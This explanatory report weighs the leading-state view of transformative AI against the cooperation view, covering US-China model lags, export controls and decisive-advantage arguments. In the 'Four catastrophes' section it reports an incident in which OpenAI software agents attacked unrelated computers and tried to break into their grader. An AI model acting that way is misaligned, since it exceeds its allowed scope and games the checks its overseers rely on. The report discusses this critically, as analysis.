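# Does the outcome of transformative AI depend on one leading state or on international cooperation?

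## What is the disagreement, and who holds which view?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or doing research. Politicians, company heads and researchers disagree about what will decide whether its most advanced forms turn out well for the world. Some hold the leading-state view, that the outcome depends mainly on whether one state, usually the United States, stays ahead of its rivals and on how it governs the technology. Others hold the cooperation view, that no single state can secure a good outcome, and states must agree on limits or set up common institutions. Many people hold a view somewhere in between.

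Both camps are arguing about transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world economy and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the term is defined by effects, a system could qualify without outperforming people at everything. Superintelligence is a stricter term for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, describes a system near the border between the two, which he calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away, but that it might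 take considerably longer.

On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump gave "super intelligence" another meaning when he told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Vanguard's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). So when Trump claims leadership in "SI", as he shortens it, he means AI in general, including today's chatbots and data centres.

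A lead is the distance between one state's best AI and another's, usually given in months. If Chinese developers reach in June a level that American developers reached the previous December, the American lead is six months. Other advantages are easy to mistake for a lead. RedState's *Trump* (2026), an approving account of the UN speech on a conservative site, cites the number of data centres as evidence of an American lead, with 376 in China and at least 4,767 in the United States. Those figures don't measure how many months separate the two countries' best models.

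### The claims inside each view

The leading-state view is right only if three claims are all true: one state has a lead, the lead decides the outcome, and that state will use it well.

Whether the United States leads in AI is an empirical question. Trump told the UN that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". Amodei, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, attributes a large part of the American lead to US export limits on advanced chips.

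The claim that one state's lead decides the outcome has a strong form and a milder one. In the strong form, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to dominate all others if it chooses. In the milder form, the leader only gets to set standards and terms of trade. Amodei imagines a state that owns 100 million artificial geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research, making drones, and so on. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. This comparison assumes a gap of years, and a gap of months would support the same conclusion only if the lead grew. Amodei suggested in early 2025 that it might, because AI that helps to build better AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

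People who think the outcome depends on one leading state spend less effort showing that this state would use its power well. Amodei is an exception, and treats good use as a condition the state still has to meet. He warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that AI could work out the intimate details of every citizen's life from data governments can already buy. He wants new legal limits on both the American state and companies, because he trusts neither with the technology alone.

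The cooperation view is that the gravest harms cross borders, that no state can protect itself against them alone, and that a workable agreement is possible. Mark Brakel argues for all three claims in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the United States to beat China to advanced AI. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

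Brakel argues that racing makes sense only if someone can win, and that a system built in haste might wipe out humanity, Americans included. Even if engineers learn to control such systems, a rival who expects the United States to gain a decisive military advantage has a motive to strike before that happens, and Brakel thinks China and Russia probably would. On this argument, a large lead offers little protection because trying to gain one could start a nuclear war.

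Brakel concedes that cooperation would be foolish if China meant to race ahead regardless. To show that it might not, he cites Chinese figures who had warned of the dangers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance. He also cites a Communist Party meeting in July 2024 at which President Xi Jinping raised AI risk. He names two influential opponents of restraint as well, the science minister Yin Hejun and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build advanced AI. The warnings and the meeting are evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership took the danger seriously in 2024, but they do not show whether that leadership would accept a binding limit.

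Much support for the leading-state view comes from doubt that any international agreement would hold. A person can have this doubt and still accept that the worst harms cross borders. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes a camp of AI safety researchers who regard superintelligence as inevitable and conclude that their own side should be the one to build it.

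The two views disagree most directly about how much a careful developer can reduce the risks. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, it matters a great deal who is ahead. The AI commentator Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even Anthropic's best practice falls far short of what the danger requires. If no developer yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, the main advantage of a careful leader over a careless one is a greater willingness to stop.

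### Four catastrophes

Behind these arguments stand four catastrophes, which the two sides weigh differently.

The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Amodei considers this neither inevitable nor negligible, because training produces behaviour that nobody predicted. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, recounts a small example from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. OpenAI is American, so the incident counts against the view that leadership by the right country is enough protection.

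Misuse by small groups is another. Terrorists or criminals might use AI to make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. A leading state can guard its own models against this, but the protection lasts only until someone elsewhere builds or releases a model that can help with such attacks.

Great-power war could come from the race itself, as in Brakel's account of a pre-emptive strike, without any AI system misbehaving.

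Finally, one regime or group might use AI to gain lasting domination. Amodei thinks AI could make autocratic repression permanent, so he wants the most powerful nations to be democracies. He also worries about companies, and gives the example of the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. People who favour American leadership tend to fear domination by a rival, while supporters of cooperation fear it from any state that gets far enough ahead, even one that starts with good intentions.

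### The public positions

Aschenbrenner set out his position in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay that circulated widely in Washington. Brakel summarises it as claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive soon, that the US government will take over its development by 2028, and that the country should step up its efforts to beat China. "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," Aschenbrenner wrote. Here he argues for American leadership on the grounds that Chinese leadership would be worse, but an American government could be much better than a Chinese one and still handle the technology badly. Aschenbrenner himself called controlling systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem, and thought that failure could easily be catastrophic.

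Amodei's version has changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure a clear advantage in AI, deny chips to adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. His June 2026 essay keeps this structure but requires members to share chips, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules, and renounce AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was arguing that developers must slow down and that democratic governments should also try to coordinate with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown may allow China to overtake the United States and its allies.

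The US government also holds the leading-state view, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want America ahead because they think AI is dangerous, while Trump speaks mostly of growth and prosperity. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and preserve American leadership. At the UN in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He judged the technology almost completely good there, but acknowledged "some bad elements" that call for care, which he proposes to leave to the Justice Department and other American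 law enforcement bodies.

Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly calls for international cooperation on AI. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He offered developing countries help with AI and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* of the 2025 APEC summit, Xi (2025) had already promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

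Most of this concerns access to AI, whereas the cooperation view, as Brakel and others hold it, concerns limits on AI. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (2026), Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged its broad application, but he didn't mention dangers or restrictions. He had said in 2025 that AI should be safe, so he may have left them out because this was an economic summit. Still, a government can want AI shared more widely and not want a cap on how powerful AI becomes, so Xi's speeches are weak evidence that China would agree to a cap.

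Clearer demands for limits come from outside the two governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international cooperation and counts runaway AI among the existential threats, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. They did not specify who would enforce the ban. "Pacing" is a milder demand. An open letter of July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used nearly the same words in his September essay to mean slowing progress so that safety research can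 catch up, without halting training.

Each government's position also suits its interests. The United States is ahead, so wider sharing of technology and looser chip controls would help China to close the gap. Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*, a Greek report on the proposed world organisation, presents it as a counterweight to American power and adds that Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its seat. American firms gain from export controls that hold back Chinese competitors and from the absence of international rules. Trump is open about the commercial motive. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*, he promised to work with states that want to become "RICH" from SI. Amodei has a stake as well, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. These motives do not make the claims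 false, but they are a reason to check them against other evidence.

### Positions in between

Some proposals borrow from both views. They differ mainly in what they would have states do first.

| Position | First step | Place of agreement with rivals | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first, then negotiate | A coalition widens its lead and denies chips to rivals | Rivals join later, on the coalition's terms | The lead lasts long enough to bargain with, and rivals prefer joining to resisting |
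| Deter rivals | States threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance | Mutual fear does the work of a treaty | States can detect such a project and stop it without starting a war |
| Build jointly | States pool chips and researchers in a common project | Agreement comes before the technology | Members trust the shared control, and no outside project overtakes theirs |

Amodei's coalition of June 2026 is the clearest example of leading first and negotiating afterwards. The approach is weakest at the transition to negotiation, when the coalition must still want to bargain despite having the upper hand, and its rival must believe the offer. Advocates of deterrence also think a large enough lead could be decisive, and they conclude that every state has reason to stop the others from getting one. A joint project would end the race among its members, but it would also put the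 most powerful AI in one place, so the danger of lasting domination would depend on who controls the project.

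## How far ahead is the United States?

Trump's claim at the UN that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot" is true in some areas but not in others. Most estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models six to eight months behind America's. The American advantage in computing power is much larger, but China generates far more electricity.

### Models

Researchers estimate how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones by scoring both on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and finding when American models reached the scores Chinese models get now. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to December 2025, every leading model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

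The size of the American lead depends partly on how it is measured. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in a later table from Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, so an American model had done at least as well five months earlier. Another method is to divide the gap in points by the usual rate of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored nearly 8 points more. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lag between six and seven months. The first method gives a shorter lag because it ignores the two points by which Kimi K2.6 fell short of Gemini 3 Pro. Both estimates are rough, because Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points, or about nine months of progress, though some of that error probably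 affects all models alike.

The choice of tests matters more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates foreign models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It borrowed a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On this scale CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two months. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how both could be true:

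| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Drawn from a public platform | 71% | 32% |

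Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so those tests can't show which is better. Developers can also train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek also did badly on hacking tasks drawn from a public platform. CAISI has an interest in the result, because its parent agency, NIST, gives it a role in advancing American leadership, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the scores.

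The table also shows why percentages are a poor measure of the lead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. The gap can be that small even with a lag of eight months if most of the tests are easy for both countries' models.

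Chinese models lag further behind American ones in some capabilities than in others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of American models. The Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag through most of 2025 had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results also do not predict whether such models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

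Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, rivaled leading American models on the benchmarks Moonshot published but did much worse in hacking tests. Of the 35 benchmarks published in July, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The day after Moonshot published them, Axios ran *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. These tests were few and covered only one field, but that field matters for security.

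Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The four-month figure does not measure China's lag, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies keep some models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. The two lags were probably similar that spring, since Kimi K2.6 is open and outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, but they would diverge if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models. The figure also does not show that China nearly halved its earlier average lag of seven months, because the two averages cover different models and different periods.

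Estimates from the autumn of 2026 do not show China catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risk, gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November that the lag could grow to nine months. These comparisons mostly cover released models. If American developers hold new models back for longer than Chinese developers do, the real lead is larger.

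### Chips, electricity, talent and use

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The resulting lead in models is only about half a year, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 120 times as much computing to train Grok 4 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but the difference in computing would be wide even if that estimate were far off.

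American companies design the leading AI chips but rely on Taiwan to make them and on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China is building its own chip industry around Huawei. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave no measurement and was defending his own government's policy.

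China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could power more data centres if it had the chips for them. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans worried about China often mistake resources for useful capabilities. Electricity is one such resource, and China's lead in it would matter more if Chinese factories made many more chips, or if American companies could not get enough power for theirs.

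More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours adds that more and more of them stay there to work. China also leads in research publications, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, but the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30. A lack of talent is therefore probably not holding Chinese developers back.

American AI companies lead in users and revenue. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Chinese models are cheap, and businesses can run the open ones on their own machines. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report.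 In Businessweek's test, building a shop website cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. It cost $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, so American companies can also compete on price.

### How a lead erodes

A follower can move faster than its own resources would allow because the leader has already found out what works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them, which would mean that following cuts the gap roughly in half.

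Techniques spread most openly through published research. A paper or blog post that describes a successful technique lets readers skip the failed experiments that preceded it. Informal talk among researchers does the same, and companies cannot easily stop it.

Open weights give rivals more, since they can download the finished model and train it further. The best American models are closed, so rivals mostly get weaker ones this way. Chinese developers have released the weights of most of their best models, so anyone, including criminals, can use them, and nobody can recall the copies. A model half a year behind the best can still be good enough to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

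Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would immediately erase the lead in that model, because the thief would have it without paying to train it. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, and would have to steal again when the next one appeared.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, and may need only an ordinary customer account. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and treats Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. This reasoning has some merit, because public versions of American models have safeguards against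 dangerous cyber requests, and a developer who copied their answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, so the results do not prove the accusation.

### Can export controls hold the gap open?

The US government has tried to preserve the lead mainly by restricting chip exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security limited sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A year later it extended the limits to less powerful chips and to more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The American company Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the rules, but the government banned its sale there in April 2025.

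The United States has also loosened its chip export controls. In January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. By November 2026, Chinese buyers could get licences for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

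Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented computing power on chips they could not buy. The rule of October 2023 barred shipments to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it didn't expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had advised that providing such power was not subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025) that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

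BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at the combined power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foreign company cannot avoid the rule by training a model itself and giving it to a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License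 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule will be hard to enforce. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. The threshold applies to a single centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting smaller amounts in several unconnected centres, though this would be less useful for training a large model than for running one. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on the export of model weights that the government had never enforced.

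The best evidence that export controls have slowed China is how hard Chinese companies have worked to get around them. They have rented chips abroad and, Axios reports, obtained restricted ones through extensive smuggling networks. They would have little reason to do this if Chinese chips were good enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. His opinion is not independent, because Anthropic supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek.

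The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues against the export controls. It claims that DeepSeek produced advanced models despite them, that Huawei set about rebuilding the whole chip supply chain inside China, and that lost business cost the wider chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. Bessent's remarks in 2026 partly fit this account. He said that China had ordered few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack". Since China could legally buy the chip, the low orders suggest that it now puts independence ahead of getting the most computing power immediately. They do not show that Chinese chips are as good, and Bessent thinks the chips are far behind. The controls could have slowed Chinese AI in the short run while also giving Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

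The measured lag does not show how much the controls have achieved. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier baseline. The gap has since fluctuated without closing, which could mean that the controls held back a rival that was otherwise catching up, or that American developers would have stayed ahead anyway. Data centres that already rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so any effect of the new rule on Chinese models will appear only after that. Even under strict enforcement, Chinese developers could still read American research and, unless American companies can detect and block them, train on American models' answers.

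## Could a lead of months become lasting dominance?

A lead of six to eight months would decide little in most kinds of competition between states. People who think such a lead in AI could decide the future expect AI to take over much of the work of AI research, so that the leading state makes more progress in each six months than it did before. The same lead in time would then become a much larger lead in capability, which the leader would use to develop weapons or grow its economy faster than anyone else could respond. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

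The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this end point a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition, which requires superiority, in technology and otherwise, great enough for "complete world domination". A state could have the world's largest economy and best army and still fall short of this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

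### How a lead of constant length can grow

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that states A and B develop AI along the same path, with B always six months behind. Capability here means the amount of research a state's AI can do, and at first it doubles every eight months. When capability reaches 100, AI is good enough at research to cut the doubling time to two months. Until then, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, every six months, so A stays about 1.7 times as capable as B. A reaches 100 six months before B does.

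| Months after A reaches 100 | A's capability | B's capability | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 59 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 200 | 71 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 400 | 84 | 4.8 times |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | 8 times |
| 12 | 6,400 | 800 | 8 times |

A's advantage grows because A completes three fast doublings while B is still getting to 100. It stops growing when B speeds up too. In general, a lead of L months at a doubling time of D months gives an advantage of 2^(L/D), so A's advantage can keep growing only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

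The result depends on the length of the lead as much as on the doubling time. If B learned from A quickly enough to cut its lag to three months, A's final advantage would be 2.8-fold instead of eightfold. It is also unclear how much an eightfold advantage would matter, since America's even larger advantage in computing power has not put its models far ahead.

In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, asked whether one country's economy could outgrow the rest of the world's. If all economies grow at the same constant rate, the leader's share never changes. But an economy in which AI and robots do most of the work might grow faster the larger it gets, because it can keep building more workers. In a simple model of such growth, output is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date in years and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. If the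 follower is half a year behind, the leader's economy is (T − t + 0.5)/(T − t) times as large as the follower's. That makes it 5% larger ten years before T, 50% larger one year before, and seven times as large one month before.

Real growth would run into limits on energy, land and materials before T, so whether a lead becomes lasting dominance depends on how long the acceleration lasts. It also depends on whether other countries can buy or copy the leader's machines. A country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone, which makes this route to superiority harder to deter than a military one.

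### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI systems already write software and run experiments for the companies that build them. The argument requires this help to shorten the doubling time of AI progress as a whole. Epoch AI's index is a rough check on this. The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rate should have climbed if a strong feedback loop had taken hold early in that period. A steady rise in points is still compatible with exponential growth in research ability, as in the first phase of the example. The index therefore shows no sign of a switch to much faster doubling, but a two-year average could hide a recent one, and the index covers mostly released models.

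There are also theoretical reasons to expect a loop to weaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and a co-author on how each further addition of computing power and data improves a model by less. This makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Better algorithms might avoid this problem, because an AI that finds a more efficient way to train models makes its successor better at finding the next one. But the gains could still shrink with each round, and nobody knows how fast. If the loop needs new chips and can't run on software alone, it can move only as fast as the factories that make them.

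In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, an American security policy think tank, doubts that there will be a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He thinks some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. His argument that progress will be uneven is stronger than his argument that it will be gradual. Gradual progress can still produce a large lead, as in the example above, where A ends up eight times ahead through a series of doublings. But a lead in programming that does not extend to biology or manufacturing would be a poor basis for world domination.

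Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the necessary gap is unknown. If AI advances through numbered levels, dominance may require level 30 against a rival's level 15, whereas advocates of racing tend to imagine a level that gives its owner power even over a rival one level behind. If the necessary gap is that large, the leader must stay far ahead for long enough to use its advantage, and it must know what to do with it. *Winning Arms Races* discusses what a state would actually do if it were the only one with AGI for a year. It could hack its rival's AI programmes, seek international approval for air strikes, sell the technology to the rival to buy it off, or just enjoy the economic growth until the rival catches up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

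### From better AI to power over others

Inventions usually take a long time to change an economy or an army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, political scientists who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, doubt that states can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and a state can stay competitive without inventing them first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argued that institutions and habits limit how fast people adopt AI, however quickly the models improve.

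In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon explains why a lead in AI would take time to become military power. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories, and armed forces would have to train with the drones and reorganise around them. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things and hide some of what they know. Fearon concludes that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry efficient, which depends largely on its politics and organisation.

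The objection that AI will take time to spread is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Fearon himself accepts that one side might use AGI to find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications. He says this could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a time. AI that can do the work of engineers and managers might also remove some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. But where diffusion decides the outcome, the speed of adoption matters more than a lead in models, and China could gain more than the United States by adopting AI faster.

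Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle because, as Fearon observes, they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet no great power can safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side would probably win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win. If he is right, even a country that outgrew all the others could not conquer a small nuclear power.

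To escape this, the leader would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in one blow or block nearly all of them after launch. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI making the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could not hide, locating mobile missile launchers, or guiding a missile shield. Fearon doubts that any of this would be reliable enough. An attack would need thousands of sensors, weapons and people to work as planned, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also argued in 2025 that it would be hard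 to undo nuclear deterrence with AI.

Fearon makes a strong case that superintelligence would not automatically disarm a nuclear power. But he admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he finds this fanciful. His countermeasures would also take time, and he expects the effort to restore deterrence to create new dangers. Most states have no nuclear weapons, so a leading state might gain subnuclear dominance over much of the world while still being unable to invade China, Russia or North Korea.

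### Would rivals attack first?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, as Brakel does, that the prospect of decisive American superiority would tempt rivals to strike first. They are answering people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before it was finished, and might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited strike would not bring full retaliation.

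Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the main reason for an American race would be gone. The United States might conceal its progress, but a project of this size would be hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, equipment and staff. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union. Finally, China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

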